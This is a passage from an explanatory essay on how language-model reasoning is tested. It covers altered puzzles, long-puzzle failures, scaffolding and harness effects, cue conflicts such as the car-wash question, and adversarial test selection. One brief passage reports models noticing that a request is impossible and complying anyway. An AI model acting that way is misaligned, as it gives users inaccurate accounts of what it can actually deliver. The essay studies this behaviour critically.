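Models that almost always failed the original problem did well on all three controls, and the large swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. The question about girls even needs the same sum as the original. Trouble with reading or arithmetic is therefore an unlikely cause of the failures. The more likely cause is the reasoning, in particular the step of seeing that Alice is one of her brother's sisters.

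None of the three questions tests that step, though. The first asks about a relative of Alice's, but its answer is a number already in the problem, so a model could pass by copying it. In the original problem, copying the number of sisters gives two, which is wrong. A habit of copying could explain many of the failures, but not why models failed with some numbers and not others. Nezhurina and colleagues used only four sets of numbers, too few to show what made some of them harder, and they name the lack of variety as a key limitation.

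Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the Alice problem was published, solved nearly all versions of it, including ones that replaced Alice with Bob, but did badly on a new problem that mentioned both. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the model had trained on the published problem. To test whether such training could produce this pattern, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions but stayed low on the one with both names. Training on the problem can therefore produce the pattern, but a month left little time for the new puzzle to reach Claude's training data.

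### Reasoning models and the swings that remained

To test reasoning models, Nezhurina and colleagues replaced the versions that might have leaked with three others. One was about male and female friends and included a sentence to prevent misreadings. The other two were longer and involved more relationships. Averaged over the three, the largest models without reasoning training scored well below 20%. Most of the larger open reasoning models scored between 30% and 60%, and OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%.

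Reasoning training therefore helped a great deal, but the open models' accuracy still varied widely with the numbers in the problem. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8% on the problem about friends, although it scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of much harder math problems. The accuracy of o1-preview varied far less. The paper describes o3-mini's variation as strong in one place and weak in another. None of the models is newer than 2025, so the study doesn't show whether the accuracy of current models varies as much.

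A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 94.3% on MATH-500 but 0.3% on the friends problem, where a smaller model trained the same way scored 10.7%. A capable model that is wrong almost every time is probably misreading the problem the same way each time, or using the same faulty shortcut, so its score doesn't seem to reflect weak reasoning.

### What a separate check can establish

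An altered problem is most informative about an ability when the tester has separately checked every other skill the problem needs. The checks have to use the same model and the same material, because a model that knows the ordinary alphabet may still make mistakes with a shuffled one. They also have to test each skill in the form the problem requires. GPT-4 passed when Lewis and Mitchell asked for a letter's neighbour, but failed when Webb and colleagues asked for the distance between two letters, so either result alone would have been misleading about how well it could use the new alphabet.

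If a model fails a check of one skill, lacking that skill is only a possible cause of its failure on the main problem. To find out whether it is the cause, the tester has to supply the skill and see whether the score recovers, as Webb and colleagues did with code. If it does, the help may also have made the rest of the problem easier, so the tester has to check for that too.

Passing every check doesn't show why a model failed either, because it may be able to do each step alone but not all of them together. With the Alice problem, a tester could supply the missing step by asking how many sisters her brother has, "counting Alice herself". If the model then succeeded with every set of numbers, its original mistake was leaving her out. If its accuracy still varied with the numbers, the failure would have to come from combining steps that it could do separately.

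## Long puzzles, tools and scoring rules

A model may be able to do every step of a problem and still fail because there are so many steps to get right. In June 2025, researchers at Apple started a dispute about failures of this kind. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles that can grow while the rules stay the same:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
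|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forward | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
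| Blocksworld | Rearrange two stacks of blocks into one stack in a set order | Rises roughly in line with *n* |

Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and one wrong move failed the whole attempt. Shojaee and colleagues excluded answers in the wrong format, so formatting mistakes don't explain the results.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, both scored close to zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they were mostly well below their output limit.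 They concluded that the models hadn't developed a general ability to reason, and that their reasoning faced a basic limit as problems grew.

### How small errors add up

The number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi grows very quickly. Before you can move the largest disk to the third peg, you have to move the other *n* − 1 disks to the middle one. Then you move the largest disk, and then you move the others again to put them on top of it. If M(*n*) is the fewest moves for *n* disks, this gives

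M(*n*) = 2 × M(*n* − 1) + 1

One disk takes 1 move, so two disks take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. In general, n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, because doubling the count for n − 1 disks and adding one gives 2 × (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

Suppose that a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, that its mistakes are independent, and that it never repairs one. Its chance of solving the puzzle is then *p* multiplied by itself once for every move, or *p*^(2ⁿ − 1):

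| Disks | Moves | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.999 | *p* = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 4% |

An extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a steady error rate can look like a sudden loss of ability. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks. If its error rate never changed, it made about 99.3% of its moves correctly. At that accuracy, it would solve 81% of puzzles with five disks and 3% with nine, the number at which Shojaee and colleagues placed its collapse.

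A steady error rate doesn't explain all the results. On the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake, but with 12 disks it went wrong before move 50. If the error rate were the same at both sizes, the first mistake should have come at about the same point. Claude also solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

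### The critics and Apple's replies

Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test was at fault. The comment credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections was that long solutions don't fit in an answer. At about 10 tokens a move, a 64,000-token answer holds 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks but not 13. Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger sizes from a revised version of their paper.

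But most models had collapsed before nine disks, which take only 511 moves. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. In another person's rerun of the test, a model had written that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models went wrong well before the end. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came about 40 moves into the 255-move solution. If a model only stopped early, the moves it listed would all be correct, so Lawsen's explanation doesn't fit these failures. Accumulated errors might still explain them, because a model with 99% accuracy per move makes its first mistake at around move 100 on average, however long the full solution is.

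Other critics blamed the randomness with which models pick each word. Shojaee and colleagues turned it off for DeepSeek-R1, and its accuracy then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out randomness as the main cause. A model can still make mistakes without it, because the most probable next move may be wrong.

Lawsen's most damaging objection concerned River Crossing. The larger puzzles used a three-seat boat, which makes them unsolvable with six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had still marked models as failing them. They dropped those cases, but pointed out that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs. That is a good reply, because a flaw in the larger puzzles can't explain failures on the smaller ones. The three-pair puzzle also takes only 11 moves, too few for output limits to matter or for rare slips to add up. A model with 99% accuracy per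 move would get all 11 right about 90% of the time.

Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Critics objected that the models probably knew it already, so Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less well known, and again saw no real improvement. But the Checker Jumping algorithm consists only of trying each possible move and backing up from dead ends, so the models still had to search for the solution. The Tower of Hanoi result is more informative because it suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a procedure, whether or not they already knew it.

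Lawsen separated knowing the procedure from carrying it out by asking for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Four models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the success rate precisely. Shojaee and colleagues replied that allowing code defeats the purpose of the test, just as allowing software would in an exam on integration by hand. They added that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training text.

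Having to write out hundreds of moves is a task demand in a test of whether a model knows how to solve the puzzle, but not in a test of whether it can follow a long procedure without making a mistake. The failures are good evidence that these models couldn't follow such a procedure reliably, but much weaker evidence about their reasoning in general. Lawsen's result is also limited, because a model that can write a textbook program may not be able to work out a method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

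### A replication that helped both sides

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, July 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the two most disputed puzzles, ten times at each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini had to give only a few moves per request, and each request started from the position the last one had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer wasn't the only problem. It also wrote less per request on puzzles that were too hard for it, which makes it less likely that models cut their effort only to avoid a long answer.

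Splitting the puzzle in this way shortened each answer, but a mistake in any answer still ended the attempt. Gemini had to get just as many moves right as before, so errors could accumulate in the same way. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most of these attempts, they broke no rules but moved disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

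The River Crossing results supported the critics. When the researchers used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, which takes nearly 200 crossings. This is easier than its length suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over a pair at a time, repeating the same two crossings. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, since Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, where far fewer sequences of crossings work.

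Gemini had little trouble with two-seat boats, although the models Apple tested had failed when three pairs had to cross in a boat of that size. The replication used a different model, so it doesn't overturn Apple's result, but it does show that not all reasoning models of the time failed this way.

### A million moves without a mistake

If long solutions fail because of small errors, correcting those errors along the way should prevent the failure. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no reasoning training, and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

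The system asked the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contained a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the position it would produce, both of which went into the next prompt. For every move, the system collected several answers and accepted the first one to lead every other by three votes. It threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens and asked again.

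Let *k* be the lead that an answer needs. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with one another. If *p* is above one half, the right answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + *r*ᵏ), where *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p*

The model's error rate on short answers was about one in 1,000. With *p* = 0.999, the formula gives these chances for the 20-disk puzzle:

| Lead needed | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
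|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks don't need many more votes per move. Even so, the 20-disk puzzle took more than three million answers.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but they weren't entirely. On a few moves the model was wrong much more often than usual, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Throwing out badly formatted answers helped, because the reasoning in them was often wrong too. Testers who repair a model's formatting to give it a fair chance may therefore accept more wrong answers.

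Meyerson and colleagues also measured how often various models got a single move wrong. The error rate stayed about the same as they added disks, at least when the model had a strategy and a fresh description of the position. This is strong evidence that a model can fail a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle even when no single move is especially hard for it.

It is less clear whether the model or the whole system had the ability to solve the puzzle. People supplied the strategy, divided the task into single moves and set up the voting. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested whether models could carry out clear instructions, not whether they could come up with a plan. Models most often suggest the same strategy when nobody gives them one, so supplying it may not have helped much. Dividing the task into single moves helped more, and not every task has such obvious steps. In an early extension of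 the work, models split up the task themselves, with promising results on multiplying long numbers.

The voting contributed no knowledge of the puzzle. If a wrong answer were more common than the right one, voting would usually pick the wrong one, and requiring a larger lead would make that more likely. The system's success is therefore evidence that the model favoured the right move at practically every one of a million positions. But GPT-4.1 mini would almost certainly have failed the puzzle without the voting. It seems most accurate to credit the model with making single moves reliably under these conditions, and the system with completing the puzzle.

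### One model, two scores

The same question arose in 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and how to win. In July, OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing mathematical problems such as the cycle double cover conjecture but did badly on these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what the company changed. One setting kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and the other condensed long histories so the model could keep working from them. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

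ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, then began to report two scores. The standard setup is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's next major model, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% in the adapted one. The adapted run also cost about a third less, so the higher score didn't come from more computing. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup.

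An updated model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in the adapted setup in November and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

A *harness* is the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in attributing GPT-6 Astra's best score to this software, because the adapted setup gave the model no information about the games and only let it build on its own earlier work. The people who played the games for comparison could remember their earlier thoughts, so the adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparing the model with them. In the standard setup, deciding what to write down is part of the test. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep that setup, because it lets them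 compare different companies' models under the same conditions.

Tools make it harder to say what a score measures. In a third setup, GPT-6 Astra could run code, and it wrote a maze solver and other programs for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human players could not run code.

A well-designed system can also help a model that anyone can download perform well. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition. Its agents tested guesses about each game and saved confirmed rules and useful scripts in files. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, no single one of which was decisive. The competition had its own rules and limits on hardware, so the score isn't directly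 comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%.

### When the tool does better alone

Some tools for controlling robots are more capable than the models using them. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared four ways for language models to control robots, mostly in simulation. A model could command the robot directly at each step, write a program to control it, direct a pretrained controller, or train a new one.

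On kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, language models that directed a robot arm one movement at a time succeeded in at most 5.5% of attempts. They did far better when they could accept, adjust or replace each movement proposed by MolmoAct, a trained controller that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements.

But MolmoAct did even better alone on the 40 standard tasks. Every language model lowered its success rate, sometimes by overriding it when it was right, so the combined scores are poor evidence that the language models could control a robot arm. Berman and colleagues also tried three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't complete alone. Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on a significant share of them using MolmoAct, so it must have contributed something that MolmoAct lacked.

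Another, much simpler aid raised Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. It was a cursor that the model could move around the camera image to find out what was at any point and how far away it was. Depth maps and coloured outlines of objects had little effect, although they contained similar information. The model apparently had trouble getting exact positions from an image, and the cursor supplied them one at a time.

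For the tests of balancing and standing, Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while a model worked out its next command. Controlling a legged robot directly in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and current models manage less than one every two seconds, even without reasoning. Pausing removes a task demand if the test is meant to measure whether a model can work out how to keep a robot balanced, but not if it is meant to measure whether the model can keep a robot upright in a real room, because that ability includes reacting in time.

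## Questions that resemble a familiar problem but need a different answer

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Long answers, missing tools and unfamiliar alphabets can't explain this mistake, because the question is one line long and asks for ordinary advice in everyday language. The mistake also shows that realistic wording doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

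Opper, which sells access to many language models through one service, then ran the test mentioned earlier, in which only five of 53 models were right every time. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 models recommended driving, the right answer, on a single attempt. When each model was tried ten more times, 33 never did. Some models gave odd reasons for the right answer. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten repeats it made the same argument but recommended walking.

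Opper also published a poll in which 71.5% of about 10,000 people chose "drive". Another company, Rapidata, ran the poll and gave people two options and no context. It's hard to know why more than a quarter of them got it wrong. If everyone who read the question properly chose "drive" and everyone else picked at random, 57% of the answers must have been random. The true share of careless answers is probably lower, and some of the wrong answers were probably real mistakes. Wunderlich compares the average person to GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. But each person answered only once, so the poll doesn't measure how consistent any one person is.

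The question itself might be partly at fault. It doesn't mention where the car is, and people seldom ask whether to walk somewhere unless walking would do. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested whether more information would help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered a version with a distance of 100 metres 20 times under each of six prompts:

| Text added to the question | Correct answers out of 20 |
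|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "Expert advisor" role | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user, who is at home with the car in the driveway | 6 |
| Role and an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result | 17 |
| Role, instruction and facts | 19 |
| Role, instruction, facts and further background | 20 |

Even when the prompt gave the car's location, the model recommended walking 14 times out of 20, so ambiguity explains at most part of the failure. The instruction helped much more, and with it the model succeeded 17 times out of 20. In those successes, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task as getting the person there. The experiment covered only one model and one question.

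### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

Models sometimes mention the fact that should settle the question and then ignore it. In Opper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then recommended walking.

Answering before reasoning may contribute to this. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that the instruction to set out the task worked in all 100 trials on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Inside the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching product, it worked in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then went through the steps, correctly noting that the car had to be there. Jo blames instructions in the longer prompt that encouraged the model to answer first and reason later, which is plausible because a model's later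 words depend on what it has already written. But the longer prompt also told the model to act as a job candidate and follow many other rules, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order.

Wu and colleagues found the same behaviour on a larger scale in a study of impossible requests. GLM-5.1 detected the problem and declined 27.1% of the requests, but detected it and complied anyway with 44.0%. They also report that the model complied 86.2% of the time after detecting the problem, but that figure excludes the requests it declined.

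This affects the researchers' argument that the models had the necessary knowledge and failed to use it. They tested that argument by asking four models again about requests each had complied with. When the researchers pointed out the impossibility or asked a plain question about the fact involved, the models corrected more than 90% of these answers. But the researchers retested only answers in which a model had already noticed the problem, so the result doesn't show that the models had the relevant knowledge when they never mentioned the problem.

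### How the distance competes with the errand

Li and colleagues measured how strongly a short distance pulls models towards "walk". They gave the car wash question to seven open-weight models and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

*s* = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking over driving. At 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question, while GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six.

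The researchers then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked about a coffee shop at the same distances, since nobody needs a car to buy coffee. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its car wash scores would form a flat line below zero. Instead, every model's scores followed much the same falling curve for both errands, with the car wash curve lower by a roughly constant amount δ:

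*s*(car wash, distance) ≈ *s*(coffee, distance) − δ

These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | First favours driving for coffee | First favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

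When the destination was 10 metres away, Qwen3-32B's odds in favour of walking were about 4,400 to 1 for the coffee shop and about 130 to 1 for the car wash. The errand influenced the answer, but not nearly enough to reverse it. In a *cue conflict* like this one, a strong learned cue (short trips are for walking) points to one answer, and a stated or implied fact (the car has to be there) points to another. On this account, the model gets the question wrong whenever the cue outweighs the fact.

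GPT-OSS-120B seems to have favoured driving mainly because it had little preference for walking in the first place, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Other tests support this explanation. The model recommended driving only once in Opper's ten attempts, and it was right just 31.7% of the time on a broader set of questions in which the traveller has to bring something along. Its falling curve doesn't prove the explanation, since a model that fully understood the errand could still be more confident about driving five kilometres than 50 metres.

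Li and colleagues measured the probabilities straight after the question, before the models could reason, so the scores show a model's initial preference, which may differ from the advice it would give. For example, GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to a coffee shop even 100 kilometres away, which it would be unlikely to recommend after reasoning. But the cue also had an effect when models wrote full answers. On 19 everyday scenarios with hidden requirements, 14 models averaged 70.0% with a strong misleading cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one.

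A misleading cue doesn't always lead models to the wrong answer. When Li and colleagues asked about carrying a large purchase home, the object's weight lowered the scores so much that four of six models answered correctly at every distance.

### When the requirement doesn't apply

To catch models that recommend driving by default, Li and colleagues tested ten models in July 2026 on their 100 newer matched pairs of questions, each with a hidden requirement in only one version. They scored each model by its *selectivity*:

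*S* = P(acts on the requirement when it applies) − P(acts on it when it doesn't)

A model that always drove would get 1 − 1 = 0. These are the results for five of the models and for the people who checked the questions:

| | Acted on the requirement when it applied | Same, when something had to come along | Acted on it when it didn't apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 96% | 12% | 0.88 |
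| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 100% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 47% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 28% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | not reported | 10% | 0.87 |

The people's scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same answers to choose the questions. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes when the requirement applied, but when it didn't apply, the model acted as if it did almost twice as often as people did. The researchers conclude that leading models haven't solved the car wash problem. That is true of GPT-5.4, but two of the ten models got every question of that type right and two more got 96%.

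GPT-5.4 made a related mistake when the researchers used it as a grader. They gave it answers to the versions of the questions without the hidden requirement, along with a note describing that requirement from the other version. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the right answer and the model's response, it graded every one correctly. An automatic grader can therefore report failures where the tested model answered correctly.

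The pairs also give reason to doubt prompts that seem to fix the problem. Jo never asked about an errand for which walking was right, so a prompt that just pushed the model towards driving would have scored equally well. Li and colleagues tested four models with three general prompts, one of which asked for the steps or resources the goal required. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by about four percentage points. Several of these models already did very well when the requirement applied, so they had less to gain than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had on Jo's question. Wu and colleagues raised scores by telling models to check first whether a task was feasible. Every request in their test was impossible, so their results don't show whether the instruction would also make models object to reasonable requests.

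### Riddles without the trick

The cue in the car wash question is a general habit of advice about short trips, but a cue can also come from one text that a model has seen many times. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, the days fit a one-night stay and there is no puzzle to solve.

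Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made 30 such pairs by changing a few words of real riddles to remove the trick. Nine models answered each question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each:

| | Real riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

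Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% relied on a trick. The marking wasn't unduly strict, because the researchers accepted a trick answer if it also solved the altered version. For example, a model could answer that the horse was called Sunday, as long as the cowboy left on Monday.

To test whether the models had memorised the riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each one and asked them to continue it word for word. They chose 40% because a shorter opening often didn't identify the riddle, while a longer one left mostly a stock question to complete. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 13 of the 30 almost exactly. Across all nine models, closer recall of a riddle was associated with more correct answers to the original and fewer to the altered version. For a model with a 50% chance of answering each version correctly, recall one standard deviation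 better would correspond to a 59% chance on the original and a 43% chance on the altered version.

This is good evidence that memory contributed to the errors, but a model can memorise a riddle without repeating its answer when the riddle is altered. Gemini recalled as many riddles as Claude and still got 86.0% of the altered versions right. It looked for a trick in nearly all the real riddles and hardly any of the altered ones, so the researchers' conclusion that current models lack this flexibility isn't true of all nine models.

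The test conditions may also have disadvantaged the models. The researchers kept extended reasoning off and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, while people had no time limit. Each person saw three real riddles and three altered ones, which might have revealed that some had no trick, whereas the models saw each question separately. In nine of the 30 pairs, the question also asks how something is possible. Nobody would normally ask how a cowboy who arrived on Sunday and stayed one night could leave on Monday, so the wording suggests a trick. But people usually gave the plain answer to the same questions, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

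### Famous puzzles made easy

Reasoning before answering helps with this kind of question, but it didn't remove the problem in two studies from 2025. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with a small edit to each, and called the results "unpuzzles".

In one of the original problems, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two. Both changes have the same effect on a count's remainder after division by three, so counts that start with different remainders will always have different remainders. Here the remainders start as 1, 0 and 2. If all the chameleons were the same colour, two of the counts would be zero and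 have the same remainder, so the answer is no.

If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each one can meet a yellow one, and all the chameleons end up maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes to this version, but it relied on the remainder argument, which no longer rules out the outcome but doesn't prove it possible. It never explained how the chameleons could all become maroon. Malek and colleagues found similar reasoning carried over from the original puzzles in many solutions, including some that reached the right answer.

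All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, while o3, a reasoning model, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. To check whether resemblance to the originals was responsible, the researchers retold 64 of the easy puzzles with a new story and the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who change teams. These are the scores of five models on those 64:

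| Model | Original puzzle | Made easy | Made easy, new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model tested on the new stories did better on them than on the altered originals, so resemblance to a familiar problem probably caused some of the failures. It can't have caused all of them, because o1 still got 41% of the new stories wrong. That is a high error rate for questions that were supposed to be obvious, and some of the failures may be due to unclear questions or how the answers were marked.

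*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found similar failures on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The best model, o3, got 59.7% right, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4%, while GPT-4o got 29.5%. GPT-4o solved only three puzzles that o3 missed, while o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed. Reasoning training probably accounts for much of this difference, but the two models differ in other ways too.

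Some of these puzzles still need an inventive answer after being altered. In one, a dog crosses a river without using a bridge or getting any fur wet. The familiar answer is that the river is frozen, but the altered version takes place on a hot, rainy day, and the intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald. A model that fails may have recalled the frozen river, or may not have thought of a bald dog. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also told five smaller models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. This raised the models' scores by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but most of the failures remained.

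### One-word changes that mislead people too

People can also follow a familiar pattern and miss a fact that should change the answer. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Nearly everyone correctly answers "warmer". If the soup is on the table instead, "colder" is the better answer, but people and models often chose "warmer". People were right 92% of the time when a change such as warming would follow, but 79% of the time when a small edit meant that it wouldn't.

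Carelessness was not the only cause of these mistakes. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again later, and some defended their answers. People also had the relevant knowledge but, like the models that corrected themselves when asked a different way, didn't always apply it. When the scenario said that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, they could usually work out that the soup had been on the table.

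People averaged 71%, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-5.2 87%. The much smaller Gemma 4 12B averaged 61%, but its pattern of errors was the most like people's. Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside models for units that responded to particular content, such as the soup, and units that responded to the structure of the scenario. They found both, but interfering with the content-sensitive units had more effect on how closely a model's answers resembled people's. They conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on pattern matching.

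The evidence for this is stronger for the models, because the researchers could interfere with their units directly. Two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons, and the most accurate models resembled people less. Still, a mistake caused by a one-word change doesn't prove that a model can't reason at all, since many people make such mistakes too.

### Progress on one cue at a time

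Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, but the improvement is uneven. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised and declined 54.8% of the impossible requests that Wu and colleagues collected, up from 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.5 the share was 45.5%, up from 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Results on these requests overstate how often models go wrong in ordinary use. None of the studies of cue conflict described here tested GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

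Claude Opus 4.6 recommended driving in all ten of Opper's attempts and answered all of Li and colleagues' similar questions correctly, yet it solved barely a third of the altered riddles. The settings differed, and Claude might have scored higher on the riddles with extended reasoning on. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also had extended reasoning off for the riddles, and it did well on both kinds of question. A model can evidently learn to ignore one misleading cue and still follow another, so success on car wash questions is weak evidence about how it will handle a riddle whose trick has been removed.

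## Tests built from questions that models get wrong

The car wash question became well known because chatbots got it wrong. Researchers sometimes choose all of a test's questions for the same reason, keeping only those that a particular model fails. This is called *adversarial selection*. Marcus and Davis used a mild form of it when they dropped the prompts that AI Dungeon handled well. Adversarial selection reliably produces hard tests, but the scores no longer show how often a model goes wrong.

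Suppose that models A and B each answer 95% of 10,000 ordinary questions correctly, and a researcher keeps only the 500 that A missed. A scores 0% on these. B's score depends on how many of them it also missed. If B's errors are independent of A's, it misses 5% of the 500 questions, or 25, and scores 95%. If B shares half of A's errors, it misses 250 and scores 50%, though both models would still score 95% on the original 10,000.

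A third model, C, makes twice as many errors as B on ordinary questions, but they are independent of A's:

| Model | All 10,000 questions | The 500 that A missed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0% |
| B, errors independent of A's | 95% | 95% |
| B, half of its errors shared with A | 95% | 50% |
| C, errors independent of A's | 90% | 90% |

If B shares half of its errors with A, the weaker model C beats it by 40 points on the new test.

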